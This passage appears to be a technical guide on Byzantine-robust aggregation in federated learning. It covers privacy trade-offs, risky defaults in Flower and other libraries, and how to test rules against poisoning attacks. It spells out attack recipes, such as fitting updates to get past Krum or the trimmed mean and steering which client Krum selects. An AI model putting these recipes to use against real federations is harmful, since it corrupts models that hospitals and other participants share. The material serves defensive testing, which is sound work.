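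Pillutla and colleagues use three such sums per round, which triples the communication. In the seven-client example, stopping after three sums gives 1.32, a little above the exact median of 1.1.

RFA relies on every client to compute its weight correctly. In the third sum, the client that sent 50 should report a weight of 0.02. If it reports 10, the result is 34.5 instead of 1.32. Pillutla and colleagues exclude clients that misreport their weights from their guarantee, and state that no method built only on secure averages can withstand them. RFA therefore suits federations that expect faulty sensors, bad labels or failed training, but not those that expect tampered client software.

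In tests where clients had corrupted data, RFA was more accurate than FedAvg with a linear model but about as accurate with two neural networks. When clients corrupted their parameters to reverse the average, FedAvg usually diverged, but RFA still converged.

### Krum and the trimmed mean under encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with numbers it can't read. Addition and multiplication are feasible, but sorting is very slow, and most robust rules have to sort. *Lancelot* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives the sorting to a separate key centre. The server computes encrypted distances between updates, and the key centre decrypts them, sorts them and returns an encrypted list of the clients to keep. The server then combines those clients' updates without learning which clients they are.

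The table shows the computing time per epoch, including the time with OpenFHE, a standard encryption library.

| Rule | Parameters | No encryption | OpenFHE | Lancelot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum, 10 clients | 61,706 | 1.2 seconds | 58 seconds | 3.7 seconds |
| Krum, 10 clients | 21.3 million | 30 seconds | 3.2 hours | 9 minutes |
| Multi-Krum, 50 clients | 21.3 million | 41 seconds | 93 hours | 3.9 hours |
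| Median, 100 clients | 21.3 million | 81 seconds | 11 days | 12.4 hours |

Nine minutes could be acceptable with ten hospitals, but twelve hours would probably be too long with a hundred clients. The "median" here selects clients by distance, so the guarantees for the coordinate-wise median don't apply to it. The key centre must also be trustworthy, because it could decrypt every update if the server passed them on.

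*PRoVEFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the key centre with two or more servers, at least one of which must be honest. The servers jointly create a secret multiplier r, and each client encrypts its update multiplied by r. For the trimmed mean, the servers compute the differences between clients' encrypted values and decrypt only those differences, still multiplied by r. They use the signs of the differences to order the values.

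With 100,000 parameters and two servers, Krum required 0.11 GB of communication for ten clients and 26 GB for 200. The trimmed mean required 0.06 GB for ten clients and 5.9 GB for 200. Krum, the trimmed mean and FLTrust all reached about 90 per cent accuracy on small photographs when no clients attacked, with or without encryption, and lost little accuracy when 40 per cent attacked.

The privacy guarantee seems weaker than Kasyap and colleagues claim. All clients share the same r, so the servers can compare the gaps between the clients' values. In the seven-client example, they would see that the gap between 1.4 and 50 is hundreds of times the gap between 0.8 and 0.9. The protocol adds a random number to each result, but that number must be too small to change their order. The proof treats the decrypted values as uniformly random, which would leave no order for the rule to use.

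### Revealing only group sums

A compromise is to run secure aggregation separately in small groups and apply a robust rule to the group averages, which is bucketing with privacy added. Larger groups hide each client better, but one Byzantine client then spoils more honest updates. The table covers 24 clients, including two Byzantine clients in different groups.

| Clients per group | Groups | Spoiled groups | Honest updates in spoiled groups | Can a median of the groups work? |
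|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 2 | 0 | Yes, but the server sees every update |
| 2 | 12 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 6 | Yes |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 10 | No, half the groups are spoiled |
| 12 | 2 | 2 | 22 | No |

The group size has to stay below n/(2f), which is 6 here. If the privacy policy requires sums over at least six clients, the operator needs more than 24 clients to withstand two Byzantine ones.

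*FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2025) uses overlapping groups to identify bad clients. The server assigns 15 clients to eight groups of four and tests each group's model on 100 examples of its own. If two groups fail and only one client belongs to both, that client is the likely culprit. The server then excludes the suspects and continues with ordinary secure aggregation.

Overlapping groups can undermine privacy, because subtracting the sum of clients A and B from the sum of A, B and C reveals C's update. Xhemrishi and colleagues choose the groups so that no combination of the eight sums isolates fewer than four clients.

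The test round requires about twice as much communication as a normal secure round, and the experiments used only one test round. A run of 100 rounds therefore requires about as much communication as 101 normal rounds, compared with 300 for RFA.

In one test on small photographs, five of the 15 clients were attackers that labelled horses as deer. Without a defence, the final model made that mistake for nearly 40 per cent of horses, and with RFA it did so for 25 per cent. FedGT reduced the rate to 18 per cent when the server removed only its estimated number of attackers, and to 5 per cent when it removed every client above a threshold of suspicion. When the attackers shifted all labels instead, RFA did about as well as FedGT against up to four attackers and better against five.

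FedGT can also exclude honest clients with rare data. It removed some of them in experiments on skin images from different cameras, which sometimes raised average accuracy. It has no defence against a client that behaves well until the test round is over. It also does not scale to phones, because the work of identifying culprits grows exponentially with the number of groups.

### What privacy noise does to a filter

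Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a client from the results, usually by clipping updates and adding random noise. If the clients add the noise themselves, every filter that measures distances is affected. Suppose each client adds independent noise with standard deviation σ to each of d parameters. The difference between two updates then has an extra variance of 2σ² per parameter, so that

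```
average squared distance = ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖² + 2σ²d
```

The table applies this to the digit recogniser with 1,663,370 parameters and updates clipped to length 1. Without noise, the squared distance between two such updates is at most 4.

| σ | Average increase, 2σ²d | Typical random variation around it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3.3 | 0.004 |
| 0.01 | 333 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 33,000 | 36 |
| 4.8 | 77 million | 84,000 |

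A cutoff of 4 that worked without noise would reject every honest client at σ = 0.01. Adding 333 to the cutoff fixes this, and large differences between updates remain visible because the random variation is only 0.36. At σ = 0.1, the variation is larger than any real difference, so no cutoff works. The last row uses the noise level that the FLAME formula given earlier requires at ε = 1.

A Byzantine client can also leave out its noise. Noise then adds only σ²d to the squared distance between its update and an honest one, compared with 2σ²d between two honest updates. At σ = 0.01, these amounts are 166 and 333, so Krum selects the Byzantine update whichever way it points. An operator who needs clients to add noise should not use Krum.

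*Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD* (2021) concludes more generally that client-added noise and Byzantine resilience are incompatible in large models. For example, Krum's original proof requires the noise to be below 24 per cent of the true gradient's length for seven clients and f = 1. If that length is 1, σ would have to be below about 0.0002 for the digit recogniser.

If clients trust the server with their updates, it can filter first and add noise afterwards, so the noise doesn't affect the distances between updates. The amount of noise then depends on how far one client can move the output. With updates clipped to C, replacing one client's update moves an equally weighted mean by at most 2C/n. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) shows that the same replacement can move the output of Krum by 2C, and in some cases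 that of the coordinate-wise median by as much. With 100 clients, the server must therefore add 100 times as much noise to Krum's output as to the clipped mean for the same privacy guarantee.

### Privacy first, then the rule

The operator should settle the privacy requirement before choosing a rule, because it determines which rules are possible.

| What the server may see | Rules that remain | What clients must trust |
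|---|---|---|
| Every update | All of them | The server |
| Sums of small groups | Median or trimmed mean of group averages; FedGT | That a group sum reveals little enough |
| Only the total, and clients run the agreed software | Clipping by clients; RFA | The other clients' software |
| Only the total, and clients may be hostile | Clipping with proofs | The proof system, and in some versions that servers don't collude |
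| Encrypted updates | Krum, Multi-Krum, trimmed mean, FLTrust | A key centre or at least one honest server |

1. Agree with the clients on who may see an individual update and, if nobody may, on the smallest group whose sum the server may see.
2. Decide whether clients might run tampered software. If so, rule out RFA and clipping without proofs.
3. Check the remaining rules against the number of clients, using n/(2f) as the limit for group size.
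4. Decide whether the model also needs differential privacy and who adds the noise.
5. Set the cutoffs in a pilot run with the masks, groups and noise switched on.

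## Checking software defaults, silent fallbacks and logs

Two servers configured with the same rule can compute different results, because libraries differ in their defaults, rounding and handling of missing clients. The papers that define the rules rarely cover these details, so an operator has to read the code.

Flower, an open-source framework, has built-in versions of Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan and the trimmed mean. Most copies of their code on Flower's documentation site in 2026 have no version number, and setting names have changed over time, so the operator should repeat the checks below on the installed release. The failures described here follow from the code and some arithmetic, not from reported incidents in deployed systems.

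### Multi-Krum that is really Krum

In Flower Labs' *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.multikrum* (2025), `num_malicious_nodes` sets f̂ and defaults to 0. `num_nodes_to_select` sets m, the number of updates to average, and defaults to 1. An operator who chooses Multi-Krum and keeps these defaults therefore gets plain Krum, configured for no Byzantine clients. In Malkani's skin-lesion federation, Krum's score was less than half of Multi-Krum's.

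The separate Krum class, in Flower Labs' *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.krum* (2025), has the same default for f̂ and always selects one update. In a development copy from September 2025, the class could still average several updates through a setting named `num_nodes_to_keep`. A configuration that includes this setting now stops with an error, and an operator who removes the error by deleting the line gets plain Krum.

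With f̂ = 0, attackers who send distant updates can steer which honest update Krum selects. Suppose five honest clients send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and two Byzantine clients send 50. Krum scores each update using its 7 − 0 − 2 = 5 nearest neighbours, but each honest update has only four honest neighbours, so its score includes the squared distance to one of the 50s.

| Update | Distances to honest updates | Distance to one 50 | Score |
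|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 2,420.64 | 2,420.94 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 2,410.81 | 2,410.96 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 2,401.00 | 2,401.10 |
| 1.1 | 0.15 | 2,391.21 | 2,391.36 |
| 1.2 | 0.30 | 2,381.44 | 2,381.74 |

Each update of 50 scores about 9,584, so Krum selects 1.2. If the attackers send −50 instead, Krum selects 0.8. A single distant attacker can't influence the selection this way, because each honest client's score can leave out one neighbour.

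The effect is worse in a large model. If the attackers place their updates at a great distance R in direction v, where v has length 1, the squared distance from an honest update u is

```
R² − 2R(u · v) + ‖u‖²
```

R² is the same for every client and ‖u‖² is comparatively small, so the middle term determines which update Krum outputs: the honest one that extends furthest in the attackers' direction. When a model has many more parameters than there are clients, nearly every update is the furthest one in some direction. Attackers who know the honest updates could therefore choose which hospital's update is used to train the model, and could pick the same hospital in every round.

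When m is above 1, Flower averages the selected updates, weighting each by the example count its client reports. In the earlier example where Multi-Krum keeps a Byzantine 0.7 and drops the honest 1.4, the equally weighted average is 0.95. If the Byzantine client reports a million examples and the others report 1,000 each, the weighted average is 0.70. The `weighted_by_key` setting changes which reported number is used as the weight, but that number still comes from the client. An operator who wants equal weights has to overwrite the counts on the server.

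### When clients fail to reply

m is also a fixed number, although the right value, n − f̂, changes when a client drops out. Flower sorts the scores and takes the first m, and Python returns the whole list without complaint if it has m entries or fewer. Take the seven-client example with f̂ = 1 and m = 6, and suppose the client that should send 0.8 is offline. Six replies arrive and Flower averages all six, including the 50. With equal example counts the output is 9.27. With m = 5 it would have been 1.12.

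A missing client can also make f̂ invalid. Krum needs at least 2f̂ + 3 updates, but Flower's code has no check for this. It computes the number of neighbours from the replies that arrived and never lets it fall below one. Seven clients are just enough for f̂ = 2, so a single missing reply makes the configuration invalid. Suppose two honest clients fail to reply, the other three send 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3, and two colluding clients both send 50:

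| f̂ | Neighbours counted | Krum's output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 50 |

With f̂ = 2, each colluder's only counted neighbour is the other colluder, so both score zero and Krum selects one of them. Two is the correct number of attackers, yet it is the only one of the three settings that makes Krum select a colluder's update. A median would have returned 1.3.

Four clients with f̂ = 1 have the same weakness. The formula gives one neighbour, so the lower limit in the code has no effect, and two clients with identical updates again score zero. But those two clients make up half the federation, and no aggregation rule could guarantee a good result in that case. The lower limit matters in even smaller rounds, such as three replies with f̂ = 1, where the formula gives zero neighbours and the code uses one instead of stopping.

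Flower's `min_train_nodes` setting controls how many clients the server contacts, not how many must reply, so it does not prevent any of this. According to Flower Labs' *Use strategies*, the server waits an hour by default and then continues with the replies it has.

Flower's Bulyan is stricter. In Flower Labs' *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.bulyan* (2025), the server logs a warning and skips the aggregation if fewer than 4f̂ + 3 replies arrive. The copy for version 1.30 has the same check. The main training loop, in Flower Labs' *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.strategy* (2025), then keeps the old model, evaluates it again and moves on to the next round. The skipped round still counts towards the total, so a run of 100 rounds may finish normally after far fewer than 100 updates. With six clients and f̂ = 1, the run would finish without any training, because Bulyan would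 need seven replies.

Skipping a round is safer than accepting an attacker's model, but it lets a single client stop the training by not sending updates. Bulyan needs at least seven clients when f̂ = 1. With exactly seven, if each independently misses 5 per cent of rounds, the server skips 30 per cent of rounds. With eight, it skips about 6 per cent. A federation that uses Bulyan should therefore have at least f̂ more clients than the minimum.

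The strict check also does nothing at the default f̂ of 0. Flower's Bulyan then shortlists every update and averages them all, so the result is an unweighted mean.

### A trimmed mean that trims nothing

The trimmed mean in Flower Labs' *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.fedtrimmedavg* (2025) takes a share β to cut from each end, with a default of 0.2. It multiplies β by the number of replies and rounds down:

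| Replies | Values removed from each end at β = 0.2 |
|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 0 |
| 5 to 9 | 1 |
| 10 to 14 | 2 |
| 15 to 19 | 3 |

With four clients and β = 0.2, the number of values to trim is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, which rounds down to zero. The server then computes a plain mean, and one client can ruin the model. The log doesn't show this because the server prints β but not the number of values it removes.

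Setting β to f̂/n is risky too. Computers store most fractions inexactly, and in ordinary double precision 1/49 × 49 comes out slightly below 1. A federation of 49 clients with β = 1/49 therefore trims nothing. A safer choice is

```
β = (f̂ + 0.5) / n
```

For seven clients and f̂ = 1, the trim fraction is 0.214. The server then removes one value from each end when seven, six or five clients reply, and none when four or fewer reply.

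A β of 0.5 gives the median only when the number of replies is odd. With an even number, the code removes every value and takes the mean of an empty list, which is NaN ("not a number") in NumPy, the numerical library Flower uses. The test for an excessive β does not catch this case, so the global model would consist of NaNs from then on. A β of 0.49 gives the median for any number of replies up to 50.

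Clients can also send NaNs, typically because their training has diverged. NumPy sorts NaNs as the largest values, so a trimmed mean removes them if it trims at least that many values from the top. With four clients, the default β trims nothing, so one client sending NaNs turns the whole model into NaNs.

Flower's checks on incoming replies concern their structure. Flower Labs' error page for version 1.36, *SERVERAPP_STRATEGY_PRECONDITION_UNMET*, lists missing records, mismatched names and a missing example count as reasons the server cannot aggregate. This suggests that one hostile client could halt a run by renaming a metric in its reply. The operator can prevent this, and keep NaNs from reaching the strategy, by first removing malformed replies and replies that contain NaNs.

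### Values that should not count as distance

Flower's PyTorch example sends the model's whole `state_dict`. If the model has batch normalisation layers, which rescale their inputs, this includes running averages and a counter of batches processed. Krum joins all the arrays into one vector before computing distances, so the counters are included in the score without being scaled down.

The counters can outweigh the parameters. Suppose a network has 20 such layers, and six honest clients train for different numbers of batches because they hold different amounts of data:

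| Client | Parameter value | Batches in the round |
|---|---|---|
| Honest 1 | 0.8 | 10 |
| Honest 2 | 0.9 | 20 |
| Honest 3 | 1.0 | 30 |
| Honest 4 | 1.1 | 40 |
| Honest 5 | 1.2 | 50 |
| Honest 6 | 1.4 | 60 |
| Byzantine | 20 | 35 |

A difference of ten batches adds 20 × 10² = 2,000 to the squared distance, while differences between honest clients' parameters add at most 0.36. With f̂ = 1, the Byzantine client scores about 11,400 and the best honest client about 12,900. The Byzantine client has the lower score because its batch count lies in the middle, so Krum selects it.

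Computing distances from trainable parameters alone fixes this. The Bulyan defence in FedSecurity's *bulyan_defense.py*, for example, checks whether each entry is a weight parameter before writing the aggregate into the model. The running averages still need aggregating, and a coordinate-wise median would work for them.

Rounding may cause another error. The Multi-Krum code computes the squared distance between two whole models, x and y, as ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2x·y. The copy from September 2025 subtracted the models first. If a model has a norm of 100, its squared norm is 10,000, and 32-bit numbers of that size are about 0.001 apart. Two clients whose models differ by 0.03 have a squared distance of only 0.0009, which is lost in rounding. Late in training, when updates are small, Krum might therefore rank honest clients by rounding errors. Subtracting the current global model from every client's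 model before computing distances, or converting the models to 64 bits, avoids this.

### Where documentation and code disagree

Documentation can misstate a default, so the code needs checking too. In Blades, a research framework for benchmarking robust rules, the description of centered clipping in *Source code for fedlib.aggregators.centeredclipping* gives a default radius of 10, but the function uses 5. In the seven-client example, the default five iterations from zero give 1.90 with a radius of 5 and 2.73 with a radius of 10. Neither is close to the honest average of 1.07, so either radius would need tuning. Anyone who follows the description to reproduce an experiment run with the default will use the wrong radius.

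In Blades' *Source code for fedlib.aggregators.multikrum*, the operator must supply f̂, which is better than a default of zero. The code also rejects an m larger than the number of updates. But it accepts 2f̂ + 2 clients, one fewer than Krum requires, although its error message gives the stricter condition. It squares the distances twice, so its scores are sums of fourth powers of distances, and the proofs for Krum do not cover it. With f̂ = 1 and five clients sending 0, 1, 2, 3.2 and 3.4, Krum should select 3.2, but this version selects 1.

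According to its description, Flower's trimmed mean weights both the model and the metrics by example count, but the code weights only the metrics. The code's behaviour is probably safer, though an operator who relies on the description will expect large hospitals to influence the model more than they do.

Other libraries use familiar names for different rules. P2PFL, a library for federated learning without a central server, has a version of Krum that chooses the model with the smallest sum of distances to all the others and has no f̂. If those distances are squared, this is the simpler rule that Blanchard and colleagues showed two attackers can defeat. FedEval's documentation gives 0 to 0.5 as the range for the trimming ratio, but also states that the function raises an error for values in that range.

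### Defaults in other libraries

Some frameworks average the client updates unless the operator supplies another rule. The default in NVIDIA FLARE, shown in *Source code for nvflare.app_common.workflows.base_fedavg* (NVIDIA, 2023), is a mean weighted by the number of training steps each client reports. A client that reports no number gets a weight of 1. If three hospitals report 500 steps each and a fourth reports none, the fourth has less than 0.1 per cent of the weight, and the server raises no error. Flower does not aggregate in the same situation. FLARE does raise an error if a client returns an empty model, and an exception during aggregation triggers a panic call rather than restoring the old model.

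OpenFL's *Override Aggregation Function* also lists a weighted average as the default, with a median among the alternatives. ByzFL, the library by González and colleagues, offers many robust rules, but its "mean around median" sets f̂ to 0 by default. This rule averages the n − f̂ values closest to the median, so with f̂ = 0 it is the plain mean. In ByzFL's *Adaptive Robust Clipping (ARC)*, the number of updates to clip is 2(f̂/n)(n − f̂), rounded down, which is also zero by default. The examples in González and colleagues' paper pass f̂ explicitly.

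| Library and rule | Default | What the server computes |
|---|---|---|
| Flower, Multi-Krum | f̂ = 0, m = 1 | One client's update |
| Flower, Bulyan | f̂ = 0 | An unweighted mean |
| Flower, trimmed mean | β = 0.2 | An unweighted mean if four or fewer clients reply |
| Blades, Multi-Krum | m = 1; f̂ has no default | One client's update |
| ByzFL, mean around median | f̂ = 0 | An unweighted mean |
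| ByzFL, adaptive clipping | f̂ = 0 | The updates without any clipping |
| NVIDIA FLARE | No robust rule | A mean weighted by reported steps |
| OpenFL | No robust rule | A weighted mean |

### A test with seven numbers

The running example makes a quick test of an installed library. Give the aggregator seven one-parameter models with the values 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4 and 50 and equal example counts, and compare the output with the value worked out by hand:

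| Rule and intended setting | Correct output | A wrong output and its likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Krum, f̂ = 1 | 1.0 | 1.1: f̂ is still 0, or the code counts an extra neighbour |
| Multi-Krum, f̂ = 1, m = 6 | 1.07 | 1.0 or 1.1: m is still 1 |
| Trimmed mean, f̂ = 1 | 1.12 | 8.06: β rounds down to zero |
| Bulyan, f̂ = 1 | 1.0 | 8.06: f̂ is still 0 |

Three variations of this test catch most of the remaining failures. Setting the last client's reported example count to one million shows whether reported counts affect the result. Removing one client at a time shows what happens when replies are missing. Adding the same seven values to one parameter of the real model, instead of to a one-parameter model, shows whether rounding changes the output. The operator should keep these tests and rerun them after every software upgrade.

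### Logs to keep

Flower's standard log contains too little information to diagnose problems with a robust rule. Flower Labs' *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.fedavg* (2025) logs how many clients the server sampled, how many results and failures came back, and the reason for each failure. The Krum-family code also logs its settings at the start of a run, but not which client it selected.

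Logged metrics can also mislead. Flower's Multi-Krum averages training metrics over the selected clients only. With m = 1, the logged "average" training loss is the figure reported by the one selected client, which could be any value if that client is Byzantine. Evaluation metrics cover every client that evaluates the model, but Flower Labs' *Aggregate evaluation results* describes a weighted average as the default, and this average hides a hospital that the model serves badly. The operator can replace it with a function that keeps each client's figure. MEDfl, a library built on Flower, wraps the aggregation step so that the server prints every client's training metrics. NVIDIA FLARE drops the round's average if even one client sends no metrics.

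A server that sees individual updates should log the following in every round:

- **Replies.** The number of clients sampled, replies received and errors, with the f̂, m or trimming count that the server actually used. A change in the model's checksum confirms that the server did not skip the round.
- **Rejections per client.** For Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan, this means the identities of the clients that the rule kept. For a trimmed mean, it means the share of parameters for which the rule removed each client's value.
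- **Clipping.** The threshold, the share of updates above it, and each client's update length before clipping. With an adaptive threshold, that share should settle near one minus the target quantile.
- **Accuracy per client.** Each client's result on its own test data, along with the example count it reported.

Rejection counts need a baseline. If seven clients have similar data and Multi-Krum drops one update per round, each client should be rejected in about 14 of 100 rounds, with a standard deviation of 3.5 if rounds are independent. More than 25 rejections would be unusual. But rounds are not independent, since each client trains on the same data throughout, so a high count is a reason to investigate the client but doesn't prove an attack. An honest specialist hospital may be rejected in all 100 rounds because its data differ from the other clients' data.

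If the server also stores the clients' models for a few recent rounds, the operator can replay a bad round with different settings. FedDebug, a tool with a Flower version, records and replays rounds. It feeds random inputs to the clients' models and looks for the model whose neurons respond differently from the others. Flower Labs' *FedDebug* cites the original paper's accuracy of 100 per cent in finding a single faulty client and 90.3 per cent when there were several. The results depend on the tool's settings, however. In one demonstration with a higher activation threshold, it flagged a working client for 70 per cent of the inputs and the faulty one for only 30 per cent.

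Under secure aggregation, the server can log only replies, the length of the aggregate and totals that clients report. A failure that depends on one client's update may then be impossible to trace.

### From symptom to cause

| Symptom | Likely misconfiguration | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy is exactly the same for several rounds | Bulyan skips rounds because too few clients reply | Search the log for the warning; compare model checksums |
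| Accuracy jumps up and down, and clients' results differ widely | Multi-Krum with m = 1 | Print m; count how many clients contribute per round |
| The model breaks only when clients are missing | m is at least the number of replies, or f̂ is too high for them | Compare m with n − f̂, and n with 2f̂ + 3, in the bad rounds |
| One bad client ruins a trimmed mean | β times the number of replies is below 1 | Log the number of values removed |
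| The model consists of NaNs | β = 0.5 with an even number of replies, or more diverged clients than the rule trims | Test every reply for NaNs before aggregating |
| Krum prefers clients with a typical amount of data | Batch counters enter the distances | Recompute the scores from trainable parameters |
| One client dominates an average of many | The server trusts reported example counts | Repeat the round with equal weights |
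| One client has no influence under NVIDIA FLARE | It reports no step count and gets a weight of 1 | Print the weights |
| Training is slow and the server clips almost every update | The clipping radius is too small | Compare the radius with the median update length |
| Average accuracy is steady but one client's falls | The rule rejects that client | Read its rejection count; replay some rounds with a lower f̂ |

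## Testing against attacks, and what published tests show

An aggregation rule can fail to protect the model even when the library computes it correctly. To test the protection, an operator trains the model on public or pilot data while simulated attackers send bad updates. Published tests are more useful for choosing which attacks to simulate than for choosing a rule, because a new rule usually performs best in the paper that proposes it.

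### The standard attacks

| Attack | What the Byzantine client sends | What the attack tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | A vector of random numbers | Whether the rule removes gross errors |
| Sign flipping | Its honest update reversed, often multiplied by a constant c | Whether the rule stops a push straight backwards |
| Label flipping | A correctly computed update from data with wrong labels | Whether the rule copes with bad data in working software |
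| A Little Is Enough | The honest average, shifted by z standard deviations in every parameter | Whether shifts within the honest spread add up over many rounds |
| Inner product manipulation | The honest average multiplied by −ε | Whether an update can oppose the honest direction without standing out by its length |
| Mimic | A copy of one honest client's update | Whether the rule gives one client's data too much influence |
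| Fitted attack | The most harmful update that a known rule still lets through | The rule's own weak point |

Two tests of the same attack can differ greatly in strength. If honest updates agree and f of n clients flip theirs and multiply them by c, the plain mean is (n − f − cf)/n times the honest update. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) uses five attackers among 20 clients with c = 2 and calls this a strong test. The mean is then 0.25 times the honest update, so even an undefended server would move the model in the right direction, at a quarter of the speed. The attackers would need a c above 3 to reverse the direction.

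Settings for inner product manipulation vary even more. Malkani set ε to 0.5, and an earlier test by Karimireddy and colleagues used 0.1. Wang and colleagues point out that a plain mean can withstand the attack at ε = 0.1, and they use 3(n − f)/f instead. With six attackers among 20 clients, ε is then 7 and the plain mean becomes −1.4 times the honest average, compared with 0.67 times at ε = 0.1. Anyone who repeats the stronger test should check the sign, because the printed formula has two minus signs that cancel, presumably through a misprint.

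Malkani's audit showed that A Little Is Enough can stop being an attack in a small federation, because the formula for its shift, z, can give 0. The attackers choose a shifted value with enough honest clients beyond it that those clients and the attackers form a majority. With n clients, f of them attackers, this takes s = ⌊n/2⌋ + 1 − f honest clients, and one version of the formula sets z so that a share s/n of a bell curve lies beyond it. With one attacker and an even number of clients, that share is exactly one half, so z is 0. Malkani excluded such runs from his averages of real attacks and added a version with z fixed at 1.

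The next table applies four attacks to the running example, in which the six honest clients average 1.07 with a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Attack | Seventh client sends | Plain mean | Trimmed mean, f̂ = 1 | Multi-Krum, f̂ = 1, m = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign flipping of a 1.1, c = 10 | −11 | −0.66 | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| Inner product manipulation, ε = 0.5 | −0.53 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| A Little Is Enough, z = 1 | 0.87 | 1.04 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
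| Fitted to Multi-Krum | 0.61 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

Multi-Krum returns the exact average of the honest updates under the two crude attacks. It does worst when the attacker sends 0.61, a value that barely changes the plain mean.

### Attacks fitted to the rule

In an earlier example, an update of 0.7 displaced the honest 1.4 from Multi-Krum's average. An update of 0.61 would also displace it, and is close to the lowest value that would. An update x somewhat below 0.8 scores 4(0.95 − x)² + 0.05, which is below the honest client's 0.54 as long as x is above 0.6.

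Fang and colleagues turned this idea into a general method in 2019. The attackers work out which way the honest clients would move the model, then choose the updates that make the known rule move it furthest the other way. *FoggyTrust* (2026) recalls that the versions for Krum and the trimmed mean severely degraded both. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, compare it with a later attack by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021). The 2019 attack always pushes each parameter against the sign of the honest average. The 2021 attack adapts its direction to the data and sends

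```
honest average + γ · direction
```

with the largest γ that gets past the rule. In the example, the direction is −1 and γ is just under 0.47.

An attack fitted to the server's rule is the most important test because it comes closest to the worst case that the proofs assume. The other attacks aren't designed around the rule, so a rule can pass them just by filtering out large or isolated updates. A real attacker may know which rule the server uses, since many federations run open-source software.

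The largest γ isn't always the most harmful. Against the trimmed mean in the example, every value up to 0.8 does the same damage. A tester can therefore search for damage directly, in every simulated round:

1. Compute the honest updates and their average.
2. Take a few candidate directions, such as the reversed average, its reversed signs, and minus one standard deviation in each parameter.
3. For each direction, try about ten values of γ, from a tenth of the honest spread to many times that spread. Run the server's own aggregation code on each.
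4. Send the update that moves the output furthest against the honest average.

This search takes about 30 extra aggregations per round, which is quick for a trimmed mean but may be slow for Bulyan. The tester should run it once with the attacker knowing all honest updates and once with the attacker knowing only the data on its own clients. A rule that fails only in the first case is safer in practice than one that fails in both.

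### What tests of untargeted attacks found

Krum appeared in 2017 and the analysis of the trimmed mean in 2018. By the end of 2019, A Little Is Enough and the attack by Fang and colleagues had shown how to bypass both defences. Later papers usually test several attacks, and their results show how much a rule's score depends on the attacks chosen.

In Wang and colleagues' 2026 experiments, 20 clients, six of them Byzantine, trained a model to recognise handwritten digits. Half of the data went to clients at random and the other half in order of label, so clients held quite different digits. The table gives accuracy in per cent; guessing would score about 10. The paper calls sign flipping "bit-flipping".

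| Rule | Noise | A Little Is Enough | Sign flipping | Inner product | Label flipping | Mimic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric median | 96.3 | 92.3 | 9.6 | 91.1 | 97.2 | 94.2 |
| Centered clipping (as Huber loss) | 96.6 | 95.1 | 9.8 | 80.2 | 96.5 | 96.3 |
| Krum | 96.2 | 92.3 | 50.3 | 93.8 | 94.0 | 91.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 94.5 | 92.8 | 82.7 | 75.4 | 92.9 | 94.0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 94.6 | 92.7 | 91.1 | 86.8 | 94.6 | 92.4 |
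| Truncated-quadratic | 96.6 | 93.4 | 95.4 | 96.4 | 96.6 | 95.0 |

An operator who tested only with noise would rank the geometric median above the coordinate-wise median. But under sign flipping, the model trained with the geometric median does no better than guessing. Six attackers among 20 clients is well below the rule's breakdown point of one half, but staying below that point only keeps the error finite in each round, and a finite error can still ruin training.

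Krum's 50.3 is an average with a standard deviation of 40 points, so some runs must have trained almost normally while others failed. An operator who adopts Krum based on that average could get either result. Reporting the worst run alongside the average would make this risk clear.

The ranking also changes with the task. On small photographs, with four Byzantine clients among 25, the lowest accuracy under any of the six attacks was 68 per cent for the truncated-quadratic rule, 53 for the geometric median, 51 for the coordinate-wise median, 47 for the trimmed mean, 42 for centered clipping and 40 for Krum. The geometric median came second here, after coming last on digits. These minima come from the individual results because six of the 56 "worst case" entries in the paper's tables are higher than the lowest score in the same row. For example, the paper lists 62 as the worst case for the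 trimmed mean, but the lowest score in that row is 47.

A test that varies f should keep the individual attack constant. Under inner product manipulation on the photographs, centered clipping's accuracy rose from 11 to 36 to 42 per cent as the number of attackers went from two to three to four. The formula for ε may explain this, because it makes each attacker's update shorter when there are more attackers. Each update is 34.5 times as long as the honest average with two attackers, but less than 16 times as long with four.

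The truncated-quadratic rule, which Wang and colleagues propose, looks best in both tests. But none of the six attacks was fitted to it. Because the rule ignores updates beyond its radius τ and counts the rest in full, long attack vectors have no effect, and a clever attacker would stay just inside the radius. Let e be the resulting error and V the honest variance. If all honest updates lie within the radius, the pulls balance when

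```
(n − f) · e = f · τ
τ² = ((n − f)/f) · (e² + V)        (the paper's formula for the radius)
so  e² = V · f/(n − 2f)
```

The paper criticises centered clipping for this same bias, which is 0.75 times the honest variance with six attackers among 20 clients. The scores in the table are consistent with this, since the rule did worst under A Little Is Enough, an attack that stays close to the honest updates.

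The same paper also reports tests in which six clients carried out six different attacks at once, and then twelve clients did so, with two clients per attack. All rules lost accuracy as the number of attackers and the differences between clients' data grew, and the truncated-quadratic rule again did best. A mixture is realistic for faults, since one hospital's broken scanner is unrelated to another's mislabelled records. It may be easier to defend against than a coordinated attack of the same size, because the attackers partly push in different directions.

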